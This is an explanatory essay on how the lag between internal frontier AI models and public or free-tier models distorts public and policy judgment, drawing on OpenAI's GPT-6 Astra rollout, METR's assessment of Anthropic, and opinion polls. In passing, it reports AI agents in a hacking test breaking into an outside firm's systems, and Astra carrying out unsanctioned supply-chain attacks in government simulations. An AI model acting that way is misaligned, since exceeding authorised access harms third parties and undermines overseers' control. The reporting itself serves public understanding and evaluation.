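# How the gap between the newest AI and the AI most people use distorts public and policy judgment

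## The steps between a new model and the public

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write answers, code and other work on request. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best-known product of this kind, and Anthropic and Google run its main rivals. These companies rarely release a new model to everyone on the same day. Their own staff use it first, then chosen partners and testers, then paying customers. People on free plans come last and often get a smaller model.

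A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given date, released or not. Some stay inside a company for a time, where few outsiders can use or examine them. Voters, journalists and officials judge AI by the products they can use themselves or by what the companies announce. Enough public information exists about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 3 September 2026, for outsiders to trace it through most of these steps.

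### From training to the free plan

Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of writing. In post-training, the developer makes the model useful, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Staff can save a version partway through, called a checkpoint, and try it long before the public hears of it. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before its release in 2023, according to Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, published by AI Frontiers, reports that every major model exists inside the company for "months" before release.

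OpenAI made its internal use of Astra public on 7 August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" cybersecurity capability in the model. Astra was by then an *internal model*, one that its developer's staff can use but outsiders cannot. Critical is the top level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rulebook for dangerous capabilities. A model reaches it if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a stated goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules.

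*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) notes that an internal version of a model may have different safeguards and permissions from the later public one. It also concedes that the public has no evidence either way on whether companies run internal models with thinner protections. For Astra, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document OpenAI published at launch, describes fairly tight controls, including encrypted checkpoints, monitoring of all work in which the model used tools, and a test of alignment (whether a model keeps to what its developers and users intend) that could block internal use. OpenAI is the only source for this account, and much of what it describes came after an accident. According to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026), agents running a hacking test had broken into the systems of an outside firm, Hugging Face. Astra was not one of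 those agents.

Internal use also reveals faults that formal tests miss. In July 2026 OpenAI described an internal model that had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture in geometry. During limited use, staff saw unwanted behaviour that the existing tests had not caught, and the company paused access. By then, outsiders had known about the mathematical result for about two months but had not been able to try the model.

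OpenAI's staff used Astra for everyday work "weeks before launch", according to *GPT‑6 Astra*, the company's page for business customers. Engineers used it to trace a memory fault, and the developer and marketing teams used it to cut three hours of footage into a video.

A few outside testers also get access before launch, and they can see abilities that no ordinary customer will. *Evaluation access* is permission for an outside body to test a model or inspect evidence about it, often before release. An *embedded evaluator* would go further and work inside the company with access close to an employee's. The nonprofit METR, which measures what AI models can do, had four weeks with GPT-5 before its release in 2025. For Astra, SecureBio tested biological skills, partly on a version without the usual refusals. The security firm Irregular set 226 hacking challenges, of which Astra solved 86 and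 its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Four more firms attacked Astra's safeguards through a special interface that showed which layer had blocked a request.

Their work leaves some questions open on launch day. On 3 September, OpenAI presented Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. On 28 September, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that, in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. The two results seem to conflict, but they come from different tests and can both be true. For the first 25 days, the public had only OpenAI's result.

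In a *restricted release*, only chosen organisations or vetted users get access to a model. OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations through a programme named Daybreak, with paying customers and software developers to follow "in the coming days" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) likened this to Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos. The developer does not always choose the restriction alone. OpenAI previewed the GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners on 26 June 2026 at the request of the US government, according to a statement quoted by Willison (2026).

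Safeguards change most at this step, and they can affect what the same model will do. OpenAI tested Astra on requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program that demonstrates a security flaw. Astra completed 2.4% of these requests under the standard safeguards and 92% under the looser "Daybreak Blue" settings for vetted defenders.

After a model goes on sale, price and workplace settings can still limit who uses it. OpenAI charged developers $10 per million tokens (word fragments) they sent to Astra and $50 per million it produced. In large organisations, Astra was off until an administrator turned it on, so an employee whose firm paid for ChatGPT might still not have had it.

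Free users waited longer and received a weaker model. News Wire's *OpenAI brings GPT-6 to free ChatGPT users in New Zealand* (2026) reports that paying subscribers began to receive GPT-6 Sol in ordinary chats on 7 October, and that people on the free plan and the cheap Go plan began to receive GPT-6 Luna the next day. That was five weeks after Astra's launch and two months after OpenAI first warned about Astra. Luna is weaker than Sol, and both are weaker than Astra.

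The amount of computing used for each answer varies as widely as the models do. In one OpenAI test, Astra ran at its highest effort setting, with web access and up to 64 subordinate agents, and produced its first working attack on a web browser after 29 hours. OpenAI's plan for free users, described in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), gave them unlimited text chats with a small model and a button for questions that needed more thought.

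### One product name, several models

An *access tier* is a level of service (free, paid, business, vetted) that determines which model and how much computing a user gets. The product's name usually stays the same across tiers, so two people who say "I asked ChatGPT" may have used different models or different amounts of computing.

Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026) describes who could use each of the three GPT-5.6 models in July 2026. Only paying users could use Sol, the strongest. Free users could use Terra, the middle model, but only in OpenAI's workplace and coding tools; their ordinary chats still ran on an older default model. Paying users could also choose how much reasoning a model did before it answered, so the same model behaved differently depending on the setting.

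Even a full model name can be ambiguous. MacRumors (2026) reported that when OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in August, it changed the version in ordinary chats but not the one in its work and coding tools. The name therefore referred to two different versions for a while. A higher version number also doesn't always mean better performance. On SEC-Bench Pro, a test of finding security flaws in the software that runs web pages, GPT-6 Sol scored 66.3%, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 79.1% by using more computing power.

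The August change also set off a small dispute about what free users had gained. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* carried a headline about restricting free users to the weakest model. OpenAI objected that the new free default, GPT-5.6 Luna, was better than the GPT-5.5 Instant it replaced. The Decoder agreed but stood by its main point, that free users no longer had any access to the company's best reasoning models. Both were right. The free plan had improved, which is what its users notice, but they had no way of seeing how far it was behind the company's best models.

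### Measuring time and measuring ability

*Release lag* is the time between a model's first internal use and its public release. Astra's was at least 27 days, the time from the 7 August announcement to the launch. *Capability gap* is the difference in what two models can do at the same date. Astra scored 85.4% on SEC-Bench Pro, while GPT-6 Luna scored 34.2%. Their scores were much closer on a test of spotting errors in laboratory procedures, at 48.4% and 38.6%, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the task.

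The lag in time and the gap in capability can change independently. A year-old product may be nearly as good as the newest one if models improve slowly, but a product can fall far behind in two months if they improve fast. A company could also eliminate the lag but keep the gap by releasing a strong model to some users and a weak one to the rest on the same day.

Because a single test is a poor basis for such comparisons, researchers use a *capability index*, which combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. If one model gets 90% on an easy mathematics test and another gets 60% on a hard one, the percentages alone are not enough to tell which model is stronger. An index uses the results of models that took both tests to estimate how hard each test is, then places all the models on a common scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, works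 this way.

A *time horizon* expresses ability as a length of task, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, first estimates how long a human expert needs for each task in a collection, then has the AI attempt them all, and fits a curve relating task length to the chance of success. In simplified form the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

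where p is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the human time for the task, β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from November 2025 that newer ones have long overtaken, METR estimated h at 2 hours 42 minutes. The model, in other words, had about an even chance on software jobs that would take an expert that long. It does not mean that the model worked for 2 hours 42 minutes, and the uncertainty was large: METR's range ran from 75 to 350 minutes. METR also publishes these figures for public models, sometimes well after release, and skips some models altogether. People who rely on the measure are thus a step behind the public frontier, and further behind the internal one.

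### What insiders know and when law responds

Economists speak of *information asymmetry* when one party to a decision knows relevant facts that the other lacks, as when the seller of a used car knows its faults and the buyer doesn't. With AI, those facts include what the newest model can do. On 6 August 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that free users would move up to GPT-5.6 Luna, and that night its staff reached the conclusion about Astra that the company published the next morning. The asymmetry over the headline finding lasted less than a day because OpenAI chose to disclose it, but the detailed results took another month.

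*Regulatory lag* is the delay between a change in an industry and the rules or supervision that respond to it. Legal scholars use a broader term, the "pacing problem," for technology changing faster than law. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, a 2011 book edited by Gary Marchant and others, popularized the phrase. A standard example is the US Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, which let investigators obtain email more than 180 days old from a provider without a search warrant. Hardly anyone left messages on a server for that long in 1986, but the rule remained for decades after that changed.

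Rapid AI releases shorten the time lawmakers have to respond. OpenAI released GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 between 26 June and 23 November 2026, and few legislatures finish a bill in five months. A law can avoid some of this problem by setting duties that do not mention any particular model or ability, but its drafters still have to guess what those duties will need to cover.

That guess is the subject of the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to change early on, when nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, industries and habits have formed around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of a British Royal Commission in the early 1900s, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

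OpenAI tried one way around the dilemma in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator that is very weak by present standards. In February it published a small version with 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. It held back the largest, with 1.5 billion, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce false news and spam. It released two intermediate sizes in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. The staged release gave OpenAI nine months to learn more before publishing the full model, which it could not recall once others had downloaded it. For most of that time, outsiders had to judge the largest GPT-2 from the samples and test results that OpenAI chose to publish. By the end, though, everyone had access to the same model as OpenAI's staff, unlike in the Astra sequence, where free users got a different model.

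### Three kinds of error

Outsiders can go wrong about AI in three ways, and more experience with a chatbot cures only one of them.

People judge from an old system when they tried a model some time ago, or read about one, and treat what they found as a fact about AI in general. Their observation may have been accurate at the time, but it is now out of date. They usually underestimate current models as a result, and trying the current version of the same product corrects much of the error.

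The mistake of judging AI from a weaker tier is harder to notice because the product is up to date. A free user of ChatGPT in mid-October 2026 had a model that OpenAI had introduced within the past month, and could reasonably have assumed it showed what GPT-6 could do. People can also make the opposite mistake. OpenAI noted in *Path to Astra* that the hacking results it presented came from the looser Daybreak Blue settings. A reader who missed that line would have credited the ordinary product with abilities that its safeguards block.

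The remaining error is to judge a model from claims that outsiders cannot test, which can lead them to overrate or underrate it, depending on whom they trust. Two days before Astra's launch, OpenAI published a score of 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The company suspected that Astra had seen some of those flaws in training, so it built a second test from flaws that came to light only later. Astra scored 31.5% on that test, according to the system card OpenAI published on 22 September. A reader on 1 September had no way to check the 100%. Anyone who took it at face value would have overrated the model, while anyone who dismissed it as marketing would have missed that Astra had used two previously unknown flaws in its attacks during the second test.

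## How large the gap is and why it can grow

The most detailed public evidence on the gap comes from a single company. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed around fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing, headcount and AI use. METR published the results on 5 November 2026 in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, but the public version still includes the scores of unreleased models beside those of released ones, which outsiders rarely see.

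### Anthropic's internal and public models

The scores come from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both indexes use item response theory, which gives each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D. In simplified form, the chance that a model gets a question right is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a sets how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty gets half the questions right. According to an unofficial online guide, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link it to Epoch's public data, so an AECI score does not translate directly into a score on the public index.

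Analysts detect a change of pace by fitting one straight line to the scores before a break date and another to the scores after it, then dividing the second slope by the first. METR's break date is 7 October 2025. *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Anthropic's scores rose by about 15 points a year before that date and about 29 a year after it. The ratio is 1.9, so a year of Anthropic's progress after the break equals about two years at its earlier pace.

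Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for METR's estimate of 1.9. Other choices of analysis move the estimate between 1.1 and 2.9, and it drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says the drop may be because Anthropic's earlier figures are understated, in which case 1.9 is probably too high, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR's overall judgment was "around twice", but it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

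METR also listed models that Anthropic had trained but not released. The strongest, which METR calls Model 4, finished training in September or October 2026 and scored 178.6. Among released models, Opus 5.5 scored 174.5 and Mythos 5.1 scored 172.5. The 4.1-point difference between Model 4 and Opus 5.5 is uncertain. Model 4's score rose by 1.1 points when METR dropped three benchmarks that contained broken or extremely hard questions.

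A comparison on one date can mislead, because the gap jumps when staff get a new model and narrows when customers do. In *If it's not safe for the public*, a post of 24 November 2026, Brinton averaged the daily difference between internal and public scores on METR's chart, which dates each internal model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it. From late February, when staff had an early version of Mythos Preview, to late September, when they had Model 4, the gap averaged about 5 points, or 5.4 after allowing for a period when Anthropic had rolled back its public model Fable.

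Dividing those points by the yearly pace turns them into months of progress:

| Gap | Index points | Months at the new pace (29 a year) | Months at the old pace (15 a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brinton's average | 5.0 | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| The same, allowing for Fable's rollback | 5.4 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| Model 4 over Opus 5.5 | 4.1 | 1.7 | 3.3 |

On average, the public was about two months behind Anthropic's staff, and AI progressed as much in those two months as it used to in four. The lag is measured from when *most* employees had a model, so researchers who used it earlier were further ahead. Even customers who started using Opus 5.5 when it was new were behind, because most staff could use Model 4 at about the time Anthropic published the Opus 5.5 system card in late September.

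The 5-point estimate could be too high or too low. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the Mythos Preview release, raises the possibility that Anthropic optimises more heavily for its own benchmarks, which would inflate its scores compared with Epoch's. The writer Ramez Naam tried to convert Mythos Preview's score to the public scale and got a less impressive result, but he used a Claude model for the conversion, and the same analysis found signs of errors in his graph. Saturation could make the estimate too low, because once a model's ability is far above a benchmark's difficulty, p in the formula is close to 1 and further improvement hardly changes it. METR warned that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, and Model 4 got more than half the questions right on each of the 15 it took. METR could not settle the matter by testing the models freely because it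 did not have unrestricted access to them, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

An index also leaves out how much computing each side can afford. On agentic coding tests, Model 4 read an average of 10 million tokens per task. At OpenAI's list price for Astra, reading that much would cost a developer $100 per task. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), guesses that companies use "like 10,000x more compute" with their AIs than ordinary users do. The number comes from a social media remark and isn't reliable, but companies surely do use more.

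### A change of pace that public scores blur

The unreleased models also affect estimates of how fast AI is improving. In its August risk report, Anthropic suggested that its faster progress might be a one-time step caused by new tools and new ways of testing. Someone who looked only at public models could reasonably have agreed, because, as Mowshowitz concedes, their scores fitted a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change in the rate. But he notes that the estimate of acceleration rose from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9 once METR added the recent internal models.

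METR tested the two explanations, a lasting acceleration and a one-time step, by fitting each to Mythos 5 and earlier models and then predicting the scores of four later ones. 新智元 reports that the lasting-acceleration version missed by 1.9 points on average, compared with 3.9 for the one-time-step version, and did better in 81% of statistical resamples. With only four models and an 81% result, the test doesn't settle the question. But outsiders could not have run even this test, because three of the four models were unreleased.

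Anthropic's public wording was more definite than its private analysis. In August the company told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, its central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. Readers of the public statement could not have known that the estimate was so close to 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

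### Release lags at other companies, open models and free plans

No outside body has published comparable internal scores for OpenAI or Google, so the evidence on them consists mostly of dates. A rough, informal estimate puts the release lag at two to six weeks for an update to an existing model and one to three months for a new base model, which comes from a fresh pretraining run. The length of a lag depends heavily on the date it is counted from. Astra's lag of at least 27 days is counted from OpenAI's first public statement about it, while GPT-4's seven months is counted from the end of pretraining.

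Brinton's average of 5 points fits the estimate fairly well. At Anthropic's recent pace, the two to six weeks for an update correspond to roughly 1 to 3 index points, and the one to three months for a new base model correspond to 2.4 to 7.3. The average is above the range for updates and in the middle of the range for new base models. The comparison is rough because Brinton averaged over many days, while the rule of thumb describes single releases.

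Open-weight models are further behind. Their developers let anyone download the trained parameters, so researchers can inspect the models and companies can run them on their own machines. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compares them with the best closed models on public sale, using benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December the strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer gap in cybersecurity, but it appeared on 16 October, before Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

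Both comparisons start from the closed models that anyone can buy. If those are about two months behind the internal models, the best open-weight model is about five months behind the true frontier. This matters for academic research, much of which needs weights that researchers can inspect and modify.

Release dates alone understate how far behind free users are. OpenAI's free users began to get GPT-6 Luna five weeks after Astra's launch, but Luna scored less than half as much at finding security flaws as the older GPT-5.6 Sol had with more computing. Selected partners got Sol on 26 June, so free users in early October were more than three months behind them in that kind of work. Luna came much closer to Astra on laboratory procedures, so the size of the lag depends on the task.

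### What a few months can hide

The figures in this part are illustrations. They show how lags and pace combine, and the delays are round numbers chosen for the purpose.

Suppose a company releases its models three months after staff begin to use them. At the old pace, the public would be three months of progress behind. At 1.9 times that pace, the public would be behind by the equivalent of 3 × 1.9 = 5.7 months of progress at the old pace. METR's interval gives a range of 4.5 to 8.4 months, and the all-developer figure of 1.4 gives 4.2 months. Someone who learned in 2024 or 2025 how much AI changes in three months would therefore underestimate how much progress the public is missing, even if they knew about the lag.

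Delays also add up. Suppose someone last tried a chatbot eight months ago, on a free plan. If that plan was then four months behind the best paid model, and the paid model was two months behind the internal one, their impression of AI is now 14 months out of date (8 + 4 + 2).

How much a delay matters depends on how fast AI ability grows. If the time horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(m/d) during a delay of m months. METR's older estimate was a doubling every seven months, or a little over threefold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's 2026 update of the measure, puts the newer rate at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. The middle column of the table rounds this to four months.

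| Whose picture of AI | Months behind the internal model | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A current user of the best paid model | 2 | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |
| A current free user | 6 | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 3.2 times |
| A free user who stopped eight months ago | 14 | 4 times | 11 times | 15 times |

If the chatbot this lapsed user remembers could complete a one-hour task half the time, then at the most recent rate the best internal model could complete a task of about 15 hours equally often. The user might remember an assistant that could fix a bug, but be asked to form an opinion about one that can do two days' work.

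Most of that factor of 15 comes from how the person uses AI, not from secrecy. The eight months since last use account for a factor of 4.6, the free plan for 2.2 and the release lag for only 1.5. The person could remove the first two by paying for a month of the best available model and trying it on a difficult task. No customer can remove the release lag, so it matters more for regulators and researchers than its size suggests.

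This calculation is rough. Time horizons come mainly from software tasks, and progress elsewhere may be slower. A free model also differs from an old frontier model, as Luna's uneven scores show, so four months may be too high an estimate for some jobs and too low for others. The calculation also assumes steady growth, but capability jumps when new models are released.

### Reasons to expect a wider gap

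The capability gap is roughly the pace of progress multiplied by the lag. A two-month lag meant a gap of 2.5 index points when Anthropic gained 15 points a year, and it means a gap of 4.8 now that the company gains 29. Anthropic would have had to cut its lag roughly in half to keep the gap from growing.

Further acceleration would widen the gap in the same way, and internal models may cause some of that acceleration. A developer's staff use its newest model to build the next one, so any lead they have over outsiders helps them extend it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's speed-up. It guesses, with what it calls substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

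Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tries to work out how much help the researchers must be getting. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. She treats capability as the product of training compute and algorithmic improvements that make each unit of compute go further, so their growth rates add together. If both used to contribute equally and compute keeps growing at its previous rate, the algorithmic part must grow three times as fast for the total to grow twice as fast. If algorithms used to contribute two thirds of the growth, that part must grow 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3.

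Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, doubling the rate of discovery with the same computing takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's estimate of the increase in labour to about tenfold. In an informal poll, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about twelvefold. The agreement between these figures is weak evidence, because Cotra calls hers very uncertain and people are poor judges of their own productivity. But if she is roughly right, internal models already contribute far more to research than the doubled pace suggests. She adds that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration keeps compounding, leads to superintelligence within a year.

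Some evidence weighs against assuming that the gap will compound. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets and could no longer expand so quickly. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Mythos Preview did well partly because it belonged to a new and larger class of model, in which case some of the jump was a one-off. But METR's newer data, from October, favour a lasting change. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck in the next twelve months, though the public cannot check much of its reasoning.

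The lag itself could also lengthen. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects this because of what he thinks a leading company will gain and lose by releasing its best model. Patel is a podcaster who wants companies to release a model before they use it to build a successor. His first reason is the work a release requires. A public product needs filters against misuse, a user interface, secure arrangements with cloud partners, and work by lawyers and press officers. The model also needs training in tasks that an AI researcher doesn't care about, such as making slides or animated videos. A company has time for this when models improve slowly, but it becomes a serious distraction when a few weeks of research might decide who leads the field.

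Patel's next reason is political. He thinks AI will be able to do some white-collar jobs from start to finish within a year or two. Each release might then threaten another group of workers, and a company might fear a backlash from the public or the government. It could avoid much of that backlash by using the model only internally. He also argues that sales of the current model would come to look small compared with what the company could earn by reaching superintelligence first.

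The political argument seems weaker than the one about work. A company that stopped releasing its best models would soon come under suspicion, since staff talk and investors ask questions. Patel's point about sales depends on how the company pays for research in the meantime. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts the combined revenue growth of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold so far in 2026. Much of that money goes into computing. Revenue and the race to superintelligence compete in Patel's scenario, but for now revenue largely pays for the race. Competition also gives a company a strong reason to keep releasing its best models, because otherwise it would risk losing customers to a rival, along with some of the money it needs to train the next model.

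Holding back is even riskier because the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro is only about three months behind. A company that didn't improve its public product for that long could lose customers to a model they can run themselves. OpenAI, which recently made three releases in five months, seems to feel this pressure.

But competition only requires a company to keep its public model better than its rivals' public models, and it can do that while holding back a much stronger one. If its lead is six months, it can sell a five-month-old model and still have the best product on the market. Brinton's two-month average comes from a seven-month period when several companies were competing closely, and a single average over that time is too little to show a trend. Patel's forecast is about what happens once one company is clearly ahead.

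## How users and voters form their picture of AI

Most people form their general view of AI by trying a chatbot, seeing the news or hearing from a colleague, and have never read a system card or looked at an index of AI models. How accurate their view is depends heavily on which model they encountered, when they encountered it and what they asked it to do.

### From one chatbot to a view of AI

In December 2023 Ethan Mollick, a Wharton business professor who writes about AI, said that when he asked audiences which version of ChatGPT they used, almost everyone raised a hand for the free version and almost nobody for GPT-4, the stronger model that OpenAI sold by subscription. He thought that because OpenAI gave away the "bad" AI, most people were missing why a minority found the technology so important. The programmer Simon Willison posted the remark on his blog. A show of hands is weak evidence,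 but people who come to hear Mollick are probably keener on AI than average, so GPT-4 users were probably even rarer among the general public.

In April 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later ran AI at Tesla, argued that many people had tried free ChatGPT at some point in the previous year and let that experience settle their opinion of AI. They laughed at videos of its voice mode failing simple questions, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash. Meanwhile, paying users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, could leave it alone for an hour while it reorganised an entire program.

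Karpathy did not think a subscription would be enough to change people's minds. He thought the most dramatic progress had come in programming, mathematics and research, with much less in search, writing and advice. He attributed this partly to reinforcement learning, which works best where a computer can score the result, for example by checking whether a program passes its tests. An essay has no such score. He also said that businesses pay more for technical work, so AI companies put more of their staff on it. Someone who pays for the best model and asks it for holiday ideas may see little improvement and conclude that the excitement is overdone, while a programmer with the same subscription may be astonished. They may then disagree about "AI" even though each is accurately describing what they have seen.

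This was one expert's impression of the arguments he saw online, without data on who believed what. The GPT-6 scores support his general point that a better model matters far more for some tasks than for others.

In April 2026, ChatGPT's voice mode gave April 2024 as its knowledge cutoff, and Willison (2026) judged it to be a model from the era of GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in 2024. Few users would suspect this, because people tend to assume that an AI they can talk to must be the smartest one. Someone who spoke to ChatGPT for the first time that month was judging AI by technology about two years old, and the app's name gave no indication of its age.

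### Who uses the strongest models

Far more people use ChatGPT now than in 2023, but most still don't pay. In July 2026 OpenAI counted more than 50 million paying subscribers among more than 900 million weekly users, or about 6%, according to Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots*. On 2 December the company told reporters it had more than 100 million paying users among more than 1.2 billion weekly users, or about 8%, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT周活用户破12亿，付费用户超1亿* (2026). DoNews used AI to write that item, so its figures need some caution, although ПРАЙМ's *Число платных подписчиков ChatGPT превысило 100 миллионов* (2026) cites Bloomberg for the same number of paying users. Part of the apparent doubling in paying users since July may come from a change of definition, because the new count includes seats that businesses buy for their staff.

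Paying does not guarantee a strong model either. Muppidi reports in *OpenAI Sees $8 ChatGPT Driving Consumer Subscribers to 122 Million This Year* that OpenAI expected a cheap plan with advertising, called Go, to attract many new subscribers in 2026. In October, people on that plan received the same model as free users. So at most 8% of users had OpenAI's stronger models in ordinary chats, and the true share may be much lower.

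In the United States, 3% of households pay for AI for personal use, according to a public radio story from CPTV. Others get a better model through their job. In a spring 2026 survey of more than 2,000 American adults, Epoch AI found that people with an employer's subscription were far more likely to use AI for work than people on free plans, with those who paid for their own subscription in between. Whether people use stronger models may therefore depend a good deal on their occupation.

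Few people use ChatGPT for the work in which Karpathy saw the most progress. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that practical advice made up 28.1% of requests in OpenAI's latest data, writing 21% and coding help only 4.6%. Some programmers have probably moved to separate coding tools, which would lower the coding figure. If so, people who know only the chat window rarely see anyone use AI to program.

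Many adults have not used AI recently. About half of the people in Epoch AI's spring survey had not used an AI tool in the past week. Pew Research Center found in February 2026 that about a quarter of 5,119 American adults used chatbots daily. Use has grown quickly, though the survey questions differed. In July 2025, *What the Data Really Say About Americans' AI Use* (Yan, 2025) reported that 51% did not use AI for personal purposes and 14% used it daily.

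People who don't use AI get their picture of it from other sources, including films. Communications of the ACM's *What Do You Think About AI?* describes a University of Texas study of people who believed that entertainment media depict AI realistically. These people were more likely to imagine AI as an emotional partner or an apocalyptic robot than as something that takes jobs or watches people.

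### What people mean by "AI" in a poll

When a pollster asks about "AI", each person decides what the word refers to. For *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, Second Raven asked 500 US adults, matched to the census, a question from the polling company Ipsos on 30 October 2025. The question was whether they agreed or disagreed that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks". An AI interviewer then asked what they had been picturing.

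Most had thought of tools like ChatGPT or Gemini. Others had thought of virtual assistants, search algorithms, fitness trackers or medical tools. Some had pictured a futuristic AI unlike anything they used. Overall, 50% agreed with the statement and 20% disagreed. Answers depended more on whose benefit people considered than on which product they pictured. Among those who thought only about effects on individuals, such as saving time, 62% agreed and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who considered at least some effects on society, such as lost jobs or surveillance, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

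The overall figure therefore combines two very different groups. If the share who think about society rose from 36% to 60% and each group's opinions stayed the same, agreement would fall from about 51% to about 43%, even though nobody had changed their mind about any product. This assumes that thinking about society causes the more negative answer, but people who already dislike AI may instead be more likely to bring up its social costs.

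Ipsos had found Americans split 42% to 41% on the question, so Second Raven reproduced the original result only loosely. Second Raven also did not report which model or plan people had used, so its results cannot show whether users of weaker models answered differently. Some pollsters now avoid part of the ambiguity by defining their terms. Epoch AI (2026), for example, surveyed 2,015 adults from 9 to 11 October 2026 and told them at the start that "AI service" meant products such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot.

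Wording can even reverse the result. In 2025 the Ipsos question about products and services drew slightly more positive answers than negative, while a Pew question about concern and excitement drew five times as many negative answers as positive. In 2026, however, negative answers were ahead under several wordings. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys that had recruited people at random and found more negative than positive views in every one. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) and *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026, for the AP-NORC polling centre) give results from September.

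| Pollster and date in 2026 | US adults | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 22–28 June | 3,488 | Does the growing use of AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | 52% more concerned, 9% more excited, 37% in between |
| Quinnipiac, published 30 September | 1,202 | Will AI do more good or more harm in your day-to-day life? | 53% harm, 34% good |
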